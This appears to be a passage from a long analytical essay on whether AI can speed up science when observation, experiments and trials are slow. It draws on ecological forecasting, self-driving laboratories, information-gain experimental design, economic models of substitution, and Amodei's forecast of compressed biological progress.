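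Evans and colleagues expect the method to work better for insects and microbes, which reproduce and spread quickly, than for trees. But even for fast-breeding animals, a model that fits present conditions well may not forecast well. *Days of Future Passed* used records of four tick species from 1961 to 2025, fitting models to some decades and checking them against later ones, and found that the models that fitted best did not necessarily forecast best.

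Long records can also show that a forecast depends on the wrong variable. In the Ecological Forecasting Initiative's conference abstracts (2026), James Clark reports that seed production in 292 tree species in North America and Europe changes with late frosts and moisture shortages, not with average annual temperature. As a result, warming has not yet moved seed production towards the poles, though Clark does not rule out an eventual shift.

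### How far ahead a forecast is useful

In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) proposed a common measure of what ecologists can predict. The ecological forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast is accurate enough to use. Calculating it requires a way to score accuracy and a threshold for usefulness. If a lake manager needs the water temperature to within 1 °C, and the typical error passes 1 °C on the ninth day, the horizon is about nine days. The horizon can also be a distance in space. Using North American bird surveys and a threshold they chose themselves, Petchey and colleagues found that the mix of birds in one place was a useful guide to the mix up to about 600 km away.

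They also distinguish how well a particular model predicts a system from how well the best possible model could, which is an upper limit much like the information bound. Chance alone limits how accurately a small population can be forecast. If each of 50 birds has an even chance of surviving the winter, the best forecast is 25 survivors, with a typical error of 3.5 birds, or 14%. For 5,000 birds, the error is only 1.4%. Rare species are therefore harder to forecast as well as harder to observe.

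A long record does not guarantee that ecologists can forecast far ahead. Researchers kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled it 690 times. The populations were chaotic, like the weather, so their numbers were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead. Petchey and colleagues (2015) cite ecologists who conclude that nothing can substitute for observing the real system, but they also cite a forecast that predicted the peak of an influenza outbreak up to seven weeks in advance. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) noted that ecologists still rarely report forecast horizons, so users don't know how far ahead to trust the forecasts.

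Since 2021 the Ecological Forecasting Initiative has run a contest, open to anyone, to forecast measurements from the National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), which operates monitoring sites across the United States. The initiative's *EFI Year in Review* (2026) counts more than 93 million pairs of forecasts and later observations, from 81 sites.

Olsson, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts*, analysed forecasts made in 2023 for seven lakes, up to 30 days ahead. They compared each model with a seasonal average, the mean for the same date in earlier years. Only 10 of 29 models beat this average for water temperature, and 6 of 15 for dissolved oxygen. The best temperature model, which simulated the physics of the lake, had an average error score 0.22 °C lower than the seasonal average's.

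Most of the ten successful temperature models lost their advantage 15 to 25 days ahead. Nine of the ten used forecasts of air temperature, so a likely reason is that weather forecasts lose their value at about the same range. The models were most useful at lakes where conditions differed most from earlier years, which is also where a manager would most want a forecast.

The seasonal average did even better against models of living things. *Predicting Spring Phenology in Deciduous Broadleaf Forests* describes a forecasting round on when forests turn green in spring. Forecasters used eighteen models, and those that relied on the historical average for the date had the highest skill. An Ecological Society of America (2022) conference abstract on the challenge's first year reports that only two teams beat the historical average. The average is hard to beat because it comes from real observations,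 although the lakes had only three to seven years of them.

General AI forecasting models have not clearly removed ecology's need for long records. In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of In-Situ Soil Moisture and Temperature*, Talaei, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) tested TimesFM, a model trained on many kinds of data series, at 27 sensor stations on land under restoration. Without training on data from the sites, it beat the best simple rules by 21–76% on forecasts of less than a day, but on longer forecasts it did 6–79% worse than they did.

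*Chronos-2* (2026) describes a similar model that did better on a different task. At 65 sites, it predicted the exchange of carbon and heat between ecosystems and the air more accurately than models trained for that purpose. It used weather data, and plants respond to sunlight and temperature within hours. The test covered a single year, whereas changes in which species grow at a site take years.

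### Reading the archives with AI

Ecologists can sometimes get a long record without waiting, because someone made observations long ago for another reason. In the 1850s Henry David Thoreau noted when wildflowers opened around Concord, Massachusetts. Abraham Miller-Rushing and Richard Primack compared his notes with modern observations in 2008 and found that 43 common species were flowering about a week earlier on average.

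Much more stored data has yet to be analysed. Recorders left in forests have collected more sound than anyone could listen to. Programs can now pick out bird calls in these recordings, and better programs can search them again later. In 2023 Zijing Wu and colleagues used a neural network to find nearly 500,000 wildebeest and zebra in satellite images of the Serengeti. But each pixel in 1970s satellite images covers tens of metres of ground, so no program will ever count wildebeest in them.

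Herbaria, collections of dried plants, have produced more than 50 million digital images, according to *A comprehensive review of detection, optical character recognition, and structuring methods*. Specimen labels may give the species and the place and date of collection. *Automated information extraction from plant specimen labels* tests a system that reads the label text and uses a language model to sort it into 16 fields. The system was more than 90% accurate on 13 fields and about 84% accurate on the species name. On handwritten labels, overall accuracy fell to 64.7%, and the collection date was among the worst-affected fields.

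Those errors matter because the old labels that would extend the record furthest back are often handwritten. Misread dates put plants in the wrong years, which tends to flatten any real trend. *SpeciMate* reports that language models also occasionally invent entries or insert generic placeholders where the label gives no information. These mistakes are harder to spot than a garbled word.

One remedy is to discard the labels a program is least confident about. In *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets*, a program classified images of specimens with 86% accuracy. Accuracy rose above 95% when the researchers discarded the least confident 40% of labels, and above 99% when they discarded 65%.

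The discarded images are unlikely to be a random sample, however. If faded or unusual specimens are harder to classify, the cleaner dataset will contain too few of them. A botanist could correct for this by checking a random sample of all the images by hand, as in prediction-powered inference, but she could not do the same for plants that nobody collected. A specimen shows that a plant grew in one place on one day, but not how many others grew there, and a missing specimen may only mean that no collector visited.

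### Events without a precedent

No one has ever caught dengue, a virus that mosquitoes carry, within Canada. A mosquito that can spread it now lives in southern Ontario, and travellers bring in hundreds of cases a year. In the Ecological Forecasting Initiative's 2026 abstracts, Keana Shahin and colleagues describe a model of an outbreak in Windsor, Ontario, based on local mosquito counts and data from an outbreak in an Italian province with similar weather. When an infected traveller arrived in July or August, the typical simulated outbreak reached 62 cases per 100,000 people. Using the nearest comparison is reasonable, but nobody can check the estimate until an outbreak happens.

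The nearest comparison can also be badly misleading. In 2006 a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome appeared among hibernating bats in New York State, and within a decade it had killed more than 90% of the populations of three North American species. Earlier counts of those bats contained no sign of it. European bats carry the same fungus and generally survive, so a scientist who already knew of the fungus might have judged it harmless to North American bats. In 2011 researchers infected healthy North American bats in a laboratory and showed that the fungus causes the disease.

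In 2007 John Williams, Stephen Jackson and John Kutzbach estimated that under high emissions, between 12% and 39% of the world's land would have a climate by 2100 that exists nowhere today. An ecologist forecasting the forests there could not study a place that already has that climate, or records from a past decade that had it. She could heat an experimental plot to imitate the new climate, but the trees in it would still take decades to mature.

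## Can intelligence make observation itself faster?

No one can speed up the trees in that heated plot, but some other observations are slow only because nobody has thought of a better way to make them. Amodei bases his main reply to the sceptics on such cases. He describes a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do, including designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways to measure. He is answering the many biologists who, he writes, think that AI may analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve their quality.

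Invention matters most to his argument. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, cheap DNA sequencing, better microscopes, and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it. He thinks such discoveries could come ten or more times as fast with many more talented researchers. He argues that the same few people often make several of them, that the successful projects are often small and poorly supported, and that many of the discoveries could have happened years earlier. He says CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

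### What earlier discoveries had to wait for

The history of CRISPR supports him only in part. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan described strange repeats in the DNA of *E. coli*, but nobody knew what they did. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica later compared about 4,500 of the short sequences between such repeats with public DNA databases. Only 88 matched anything, and most of those matched viruses or other DNA that invades bacteria. He concluded that the repeats were part of an immune system, and published the idea in 2005 after several journals had rejected it. Researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed it by experiment in 2007. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to aim the system's cutting enzyme at any chosen stretch of DNA.

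Mojica's comparison would probably have failed in 1987, because biologists had sequenced very few viruses by then. A better reasoner might have made it some years before he did, and might have thought of gene editing soon after 2007. That would have saved several years, but not 25.

Amodei's other two reasons are also weaker than they look. The same people may make several discoveries because they are more skilled, as he thinks, or because an early success brings them money, students and equipment. His list also leaves out instruments that no small project could build. In 1972 the physicist Rainer Weiss worked out how to detect gravitational waves with lasers and described the main sources of noise. The detectors that grew out of his design had to measure changes in the length of a four-kilometre arm as small as a few thousandths of the width of a proton. They first did so in 2015. For most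 of those 43 years, physicists had the basic idea but were short of money and engineering.

Limited instruments and a reluctance to look both delayed the discovery of planets around other stars. In 1952 Otto Struve pointed out that giant planets might orbit very close to their stars, and that existing instruments could detect the heaviest of them by the star's wobble. Few astronomers looked, because the giant planets they knew of were all far from the Sun. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a planet that orbits its star every four days, but it was too light for the instruments of 1952 to detect.

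Many of the tools Amodei lists came from things that are cheap to study, such as bacteria and algae, so a lack of ingenuity probably limited progress more often in biology than in astronomy. His figures of one discovery a year and a tenfold speed-up are still guesses. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay that takes up his argument, holds that new tools ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work, while Amodei holds that much of this understanding comes from new tools. If both are right, some tools can't be developed until earlier ones exist.

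### Choosing the next measurement

Better reasoning can also get more out of existing instruments. Suppose a toxin kills cells above some dose between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within a thousandth. She could test 999 evenly spaced doses at once. Or she could test 0.5 first, then 0.25 if the cells die and 0.75 if they live, and so on. Each result halves the range, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024.

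The second method needs a hundredth of the tests but takes ten rounds, because she cannot choose a dose until she has seen the previous result. She can also compromise by testing several doses in each round:

| Rounds | Doses tested in each round | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Most of the saving comes from the second round, so a researcher will probably prefer two rounds if each test takes a year. If each test takes only an hour, she may as well do ten.

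Few problems divide this neatly, but the same principle applies to any experiment. The expected information gain of an experiment a is

EIG(a) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where H is uncertainty in bits, θ is the unknown quantity, y is the result, and E is the average over the results she might get, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. This is the mutual information from the section on limits, calculated before she does the experiment. Testing a dose of 0.5 gains 1 bit. Testing 0.9 gains only 0.47 on average, because she is already 90% sure that the cells will die.

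Experiments also differ in cost and risk. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives automated laboratories a rule for choosing experiments. The rule adds the expected usefulness of the result to the information gain, subtracts the cost and the risk, each with its own weight, and picks the experiment with the highest total.

Noise reduces the advantage of choosing tests well. Suppose each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. All ten answers in the halving method are then right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake permanently sends the search into the wrong half. The best possible test now yields 0.53 bits of information, so she needs at least 19 tests however cleverly she plans them.

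The loss is greater when the response itself is gradual. Suppose the chance that a culture dies climbs from 12% to 88% over a fifth of the dose range. Finding the midpoint to within about 0.01 takes about 100 tests if she runs them all at the most informative dose, and about 500 if she spaces them evenly. For an error of 0.001, the numbers are 10,000 and 50,000. Her hundredfold advantage shrinks to fivefold because each result near the midpoint is close to a coin toss, so she has to repeat the test many times whichever dose she chooses.

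A wrong model can make clever choices worse than naive ones. Suppose she is studying a drug that works only at doses between 0.3 and 0.4, but assumes that it works at every dose above some threshold. She tests 0.5, sees no effect, and spends the rest of her tests between 0.5 and 1. The evenly spaced tests would have found the effect at once. The formula would not have revealed her mistake, because it averages over the hypotheses on her list and assigns no value to finding out that the whole list is wrong. DeBardeleben recommends that large research facilities reserve some of their time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind their other work.

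### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Machines have chosen experiments in this way for more than twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to find out what yeast genes do. Adam listed rival hypotheses in formal logic, picked experiments that would separate them, carried them out, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King's group reported in 2004 that this way of choosing experiments did about as well as people. To reach the same accuracy, it cost a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random and about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one.

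Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs, and King regards it as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. In these, a program proposes experiments, robots run them, and the program uses the results to choose the next ones. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a well-known early example, a mobile robot in a chemistry laboratory that searched for a better catalyst by varying ten ingredients. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with.

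How many experiments such laboratories save depends heavily on what they are compared with. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 comparisons from 42 studies. The median saving was sixfold, and savings tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. But the comparison was usually with choosing experiments at random, which isn't how chemists work and is more effective than it sounds. The best of 100 random experiments typically falls in the top 0.7% of all possible results, and a sixfold saving means reaching that level with about 17. In one of the studies, the method needed 40% fewer experiments than two other ways of tuning the same kind of program, a saving of less than twofold.

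Most of the comparisons also used old tables of results instead of new experiments. This is cheap, but the program can choose only among experiments that somebody has already done. Of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found, only 40% made any direct effort to measure performance.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report the largest recent demonstration in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and various chemicals. GPT-5 proposed the mixtures and the robots tested nearly 30,000 of them in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, against $698 for the best earlier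 method, and yielded 27% more of it.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to GPT-5's choices. The $698 comes from a rival group's paper, and Smith's team did not run that mixture again. After the third round, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and gave GPT-5 internet access and a copy of the rival paper. Costs then fell sharply, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The DNA and the extract make up more than 90% of the earlier method's cost, and the protocol fixed both at smaller amounts than the rival group had used. GPT-5 found chemicals that gave more protein despite these limits. Before it saw the rival paper, it had already suggested several of the ingredients that paper's savings depended on, so it was not simply copying.

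The team did not report how many experiments a simpler program would have needed, so the work shows that the loop runs but not that it saves observations. Every author worked at one of the two companies during the research or has joined one since. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the good mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced enough of six to see in a standard laboratory test.

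Smaller studies do compare methods of choosing experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes to match a target pattern of absorbed light, in six campaigns of 48 rounds each. A language model seemed to reach the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, the usual method, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. Part of the saving probably came from prior knowledge. The light that a mixture absorbs is roughly the sum of what each dye absorbs, which a language model has already learned from textbooks but a standard optimiser has to learn from the results.

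*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) reports a larger saving on benchmark problems in physics, chemistry and gene regulation. Its system picks experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, as Adam did. The strongest rival methods that also chose their experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many. A program supplies the results in these tests, so there are no spilled samples, impure chemicals or drifting instruments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that language models don't remove the engineering that a real laboratory needs. The A-Lab's robots, for example, made many crystals that its software misidentified.

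Independent testing of AI agents for science is only beginning. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives general-purpose AI agents a simulated laboratory that holds mostly published measurements and reveals them only on request. People who did not build an agent can use the simulation to check the agent's work, but it can't test agents on experiments that nobody has done.

### The hypothesis that nothing happens

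A program that chooses experiments by information gain depends on its list of hypotheses, and AI models tend to leave out an important one, that there is no effect. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research problems behind recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked for hypotheses. A program counted how often the hypotheses claimed that there was no effect, relationship or difference. Human authors rarely made such claims, and all 26 models made them even less often.

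Leaving "no effect" off a program's list of hypotheses can lead it to choose the wrong experiment. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of having no effect, a 5% chance of working through receptor A and a 5% chance of working through receptor B, and that it binds to one of the two receptors even if it has no effect. Testing whether the drug works gives 0.47 bits of information on average, while testing which receptor it binds to gives only 0.1. A program that considers only A and B scores the receptor test at 1 bit and the test of whether the drug works at zero.

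Someone who knows about the gap can add "no effect" to the list, and newer models may do so without help. But the program also needs a sensible probability for that option, and the literature is a poor guide because researchers seldom publish failures. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 leading models tended to converge on similar hypotheses. If that is right, a thousand copies working in parallel may propose much the same experiments.

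Bisht and colleagues also worry about results that contradict the textbooks. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation as an error. This is speculation, and many human experts also discarded the observation.

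### Steps that cannot run side by side

Some experiments depend on the results of others, which Amodei calls serial dependence. He gives it as one reason for guessing at a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. A project that needs ten three-month mouse studies in a row takes two and a half years, however many laboratories work on it.

Extra laboratories can help if the researcher can list every possible next step in advance. With ten yes-or-no steps there are 1,023 possible studies, and she could run them all at once, much as the 999 doses replaced ten rounds of halving. But often she cannot list them. The CRISPR experiment of 2012 needed two RNA molecules, and Charpentier's group had discovered the role of the second only the year before, so a planner in 2009 could not have included that experiment. Better reasoning can still cut the number of rounds by avoiding dead ends and designing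 each experiment to answer several questions. Amodei thinks that most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. That would produce more discoveries but would not make any one of them faster.

Faster experiments also shorten the wait, but the speed of biological processes limits how fast they can be. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, human cells in a dish take about a day, and a mouse pregnancy lasts three weeks. In Smith and colleagues' project, each mixture usually had to sit for 20 hours, no matter how quickly GPT-5 could read the result. This helps explain why self-driving laboratories have mostly worked on dyes, catalysts, yeast and proteins. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where samples and procedures can be standardised, and much less where science depends on field campaigns, large facilities or one-off events.

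Amodei hopes AI will eventually find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or develop cell and animal models that better predict what happens in people. For slow diseases, these models, like early markers, would have to be checked against patients' outcomes over a long time.

There is no experiment to speed up for the climate or for an extinct species. Australia's gastric-brooding frogs swallowed their eggs and raised the young in their stomachs, which stopped making acid while the young developed. Physiologists had begun to study how this happened, because it might help treat stomach ulcers, when both species disappeared in the 1980s. Museums still hold preserved frogs, and a very capable AI might infer a good deal from their DNA, but nobody can measure a living stomach as it stops making acid.

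### Where new sensors still help

Inventing a better sensor may be the most useful thing intelligence can do for a slow field, but the gain depends on where the noise comes from. The trial described earlier needed 525 patients per group to detect a 2-unit fall in blood pressure because readings varied by 10 units. Suppose that 6 of those units come from the cuff and ordinary changes during the day, and 8 from lasting differences between patients (the squares add, so 36 + 64 = 100). A wearable sensor that measures all day could remove nearly all of the variation from the cuff and daily changes, but no sensor can remove the lasting differences between patients, so the trial would still need about 336 patients per group.

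The same goes for the population that shrinks by 3% a year while its counts scatter by 20%. If half the variance in the counts comes from animals that the ecologist missed, then cameras and sound recorders that missed none would cut the wait to detect the decline from about 16 years to about 13. The rest of the variance comes from real good and bad years. In the global temperature record, most of the year-to-year noise is real weather, so better thermometers would hardly shorten the wait.

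New sensors help more where nobody was measuring before. Since about 2000, the international Argo programme has released thousands of floats that sink to 2,000 metres and rise again every ten days, recording temperature and salinity on the way up. Before then, ships had rarely measured the deep Southern Ocean in winter. If engineers had built the floats 30 years earlier, oceanographers would now have a record more than twice as long. Greater intelligence now cannot recover the measurements missing from those years.

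## How fast could science go if thinking were cheap and observation were not?

Suppose a research programme takes ten years. For four of those years its scientists read, plan and analyse, and for the other six they wait for results from patients, cells or forests. If thinking becomes k times as fast, the programme takes 6 + 4/k years, so it speeds up by a factor of

10 / (6 + 4/k)

The programme takes 6.4 years when thinking is ten times as fast and 6.04 years when it is a hundred times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the six years of waiting, so the programme can never go more than 10/6, or about 1.67, times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies whenever they speed up only one part of a computation.

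Getting data sooner increases the most that extra thinking can speed up science. If scientists get their results in three years instead of six, unlimited thinking makes the programme 3.33 times as fast. Some waits can be shortened. In directed evolution, for example, researchers breed better proteins over many generations, and new machines may make each generation much faster. But the method needs a goal that researchers can measure quickly, as Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* points out, so it doesn't suit goals such as survival after ten years.

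The calculation applies to one programme. A thousand programmes running in parallel could produce a thousand results, each six years after its programme began. With enough laboratories and patients, abundant thinking could therefore greatly increase the number of discoveries per year without making any one arrive much sooner.

### When thinking can replace data

The first model keeps thinking and waiting apart, but a researcher who plans better may need fewer experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily one input can replace another. If a science produces results from intelligence I and data D, and both have equal weight, a standard formula is

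output = [½ I^ρ + ½ D^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the elasticity. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(I × D).) With I and D both at 1, output is 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

output = 1 / (½/I + ½/D)

As I grows, the first term in the bottom line shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2. The table shows what happens at other elasticities if the amount of data stays the same.

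| Elasticity σ | Output if I = 10 | Output if I = 100 | Output if I is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling on output with unlimited intelligence rises in proportion to the data. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the data raises that ceiling from 2 to 4. The ten-year programme fits the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 0.4 for thinking and 0.6 for waiting.

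The result depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. At σ = 0.2, a superintelligence would add 19% to a science's output, and at σ = 0.8 it could multiply that output by 16. People who disagree about what AI will do for science may just be assuming different elasticities.

### What economists have assumed

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this kind of formula to research. He treats research as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and assumes that the elasticity between tasks is below 1 (0.5 in his main example), so the weakest tasks hold back the rest. He also assumes that about a third of research spending goes to things other than people's pay, and asks what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do.

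Progress would be 2.25 times as fast if AI did, instantly and for free, the tasks that account for a third of a laboratory's time and spending. Removing that third of the delay makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks makes those 1.5 times as fast too. But much of that third of the spending pays for microscopes, telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI improves only half of the third, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

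The gains are much larger if AI also takes over people's tasks. With unlimited intelligence, progress could be at most 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of them and 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He adds that a 225-fold speedup would be harder to reach if instruments remained a bottleneck. If half the machine spending still went on instruments that AI had not improved, the same arithmetic would give a maximum speedup of about 18 times.

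Even that is probably too optimistic for a data-limited field, because in Jones's model the laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them. Spending more on a ten-year trial can add patients, but it can't shorten the ten years of follow-up.

Jones takes the elasticity of 0.5 from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated it from differences among researchers, so it measures how well one colleague can make up for another, which may differ from how well reasoning can make up for missing observations. Jones also argues, more simply, that his computer does matrix arithmetic in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

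Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, and assume the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Adding intelligence then helps less and less, which they call intelligence saturation. They acknowledge that saturation follows directly from this assumption and would not happen with an elasticity above 1. They took their value from research on how manufacturers substitute machines for workers.

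Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that medical research has yielded less per unit of effort since at least the 1980s, even though researchers gained far more computing power. This is consistent with saturation, but it would also happen if scientists had made the easiest discoveries first, so we can't infer from it whether medicine was limited by a lack of thinking or a lack of data.

Nobody has measured the elasticity between intelligence and data for a whole science, and a single number may not exist. In the earlier toxin example, good planning cut the number of tests from 999 to 10, but 10 was the information bound, so no amount of further cleverness could reduce it. A formula with a constant elasticity can't describe substitution that works very well up to a limit and then stops.

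Weather forecasters can already rerun old forecasts with a different model or with fewer observations. By combining the two tests, they could roughly measure how far a better model makes up for missing data. The answer would probably differ between two-day and ten-day forecasts.

### A field that does not have to wait

Without measured elasticities, the next best evidence comes from comparing fields. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, because a computer can often check a result as soon as someone finds it.

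The degree–diameter problem is a good example. Suppose an airline wants to connect as many cities as possible, but no city can have more than three direct routes and every trip must take at most two flights. The largest possible network has ten cities. Mathematicians call the first limit the degree and the second the diameter. For most larger limits nobody knows the best network, and the mathematician Francesc Comellas keeps a table of the largest found so far for 126 combinations of degree and diameter.

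DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, counted 192 record replacements in this table between the start of 2026 and 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 combinations. *New results on the degree-diameter problem for undirected graphs* (Comellas, 2025) listed new records for only 16 combinations in the eleven or so years after a 2013 survey.

DeBardeleben cautions that the older records are incomplete and that his count does not prove AI caused the increase. The table gives some further evidence on whether it did. Many of the 2026 entries on its page for a diameter of five, *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*, credit AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. For a degree of ten, the record stood at 13,203 cities until August 2026. Within six weeks, people working with AI tools raised it three times, to 33,397. The last and largest jump came from folding up a bigger structure that mathematicians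 already knew, so it took more than a faster search.

For a degree of eight, the record rose on 15 August and again on 17 August. Work that depends on experiments moved much more slowly in the same year. When GPT-5 chose mixtures for Ginkgo's robots to test, six rounds took six months. The Phase III trial of the lung drug rentosertib began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, however many AI systems are available to analyse the results.

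This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of waiting, since the fields differ in other ways. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check their answers, so they may be better at mathematics than at biology. Even within mathematics, the table is an easy target, because it holds many separate problems and anyone can check a new network by counting steps. Many new records in the table do not mean that mathematicians' understanding of their subject is growing 50 times as fast.

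### The scarcity inversion

Mathematics already shows signs of a bottleneck in human review rather than observation. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts from it in October 2026. A computer has checked many of the proofs, but the others may contain errors, and mathematicians now have to review them and work out how they fit with what is already known.

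DeBardeleben calls this kind of change the scarcity inversion. He assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer, and sets aside whether or when that will happen. Hypotheses, software and analyses would then be plentiful. Four other things would become the main limits:

- choosing which questions are worth pursuing
- getting access to the physical world through experiments and observations
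- working out which claims the evidence supports
- having institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and the testing instrument has time for only two. If the agents proposed a million compositions, the instrument would still test only two, though those two might be better chosen.

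DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable AI should also make it easier to choose questions and judge evidence, since both are forms of reasoning. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or an institution's authority to accept a risk.

This reply is convincing, but accepting it means dropping part of DeBardeleben's list. If AI became as capable as he assumes, it could do much of the choosing of questions and judging of evidence, and the lasting shortages would be of observations and authority. Institutions could also speed up their decisions if they wanted to, so observations would be the hardest limit. National laboratories own many of the facilities that he expects to become more valuable, so his employer would benefit if people accepted his argument. That is no reason to reject it, and the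 graph records support the part about mathematics.

### A century of biology in a decade?

The best-known forecast of how these limits would combine is Amodei's guess that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI is developed.

He doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. He thinks experiments have an unavoidable delay, and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times to learn things that "can't be deduced logically".

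Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and even 1,000 years in 10 is the same hundredfold rate as 100 years in one. This makes sense if the wait for discoveries doesn't limit how many arrive, as with the thousand programmes running side by side. The first discoveries would take a few years, but a great many could then arrive at once.

The weak point in these forecasts is that some experiments can't start until others finish. If discoveries build on earlier ones, 1,000 years of progress contains much longer chains of experiments than 100 years does. Even the more modest forecast works only if the longest chain in a century of biology involves less than ten years of unavoidable waiting. Amodei believes that most major discoveries are independent of one another, but he doesn't estimate how long the chains are.

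Some critics think the forecast is too fast. Teslo argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today. Amodei allows about a year to test a drug and assumes a few attempts in sequence, which would fit easily into a decade. But only three consecutive trials as long as rentosertib's would fit into that decade.

Jones responds to Amodei more directly. He calculates that, at an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely capable AI would make progress ten times as fast only if it took over about half the research tasks that people now do. If half the spending on machines still went on instruments that AI had not improved, AI would have to take over nearly four-fifths of those tasks. Amodei would probably accept that condition, since his "virtual biologist" would run the experiments too. So they disagree partly about how soon machines could take over laboratory work.

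Others think the forecast is too slow. Amodei expected a minority of readers to find it "pretty tame", and told them to "touch grass". He added that the pace he predicted is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. That is a reason not to want faster progress, but it doesn't show that faster progress is impossible.

Amodei's own essay contains a better argument for expecting faster progress. He writes that the other limits would hold intelligence back at first, but that over time it would find ways around many of them. Each such shortcut would reduce the waiting and so raise the ceiling on the speed of progress. But researchers would have to check a new shortcut against the slow method before relying on it, so these gains are more likely late in the decade than early.

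Amodei's forecast is most believable for laboratory tools and for diseases in which a drug's effect shows within months. It is least believable for ageing and slow diseases, where studies could outlast the decade. His premise that AI would make major discoveries ten times as frequent will be easier to test than the forecast. If AI of the kind he describes had been at work for several years and biologists were still making about one major discovery a year, there would be strong reason to doubt the forecast long before the decade ended.
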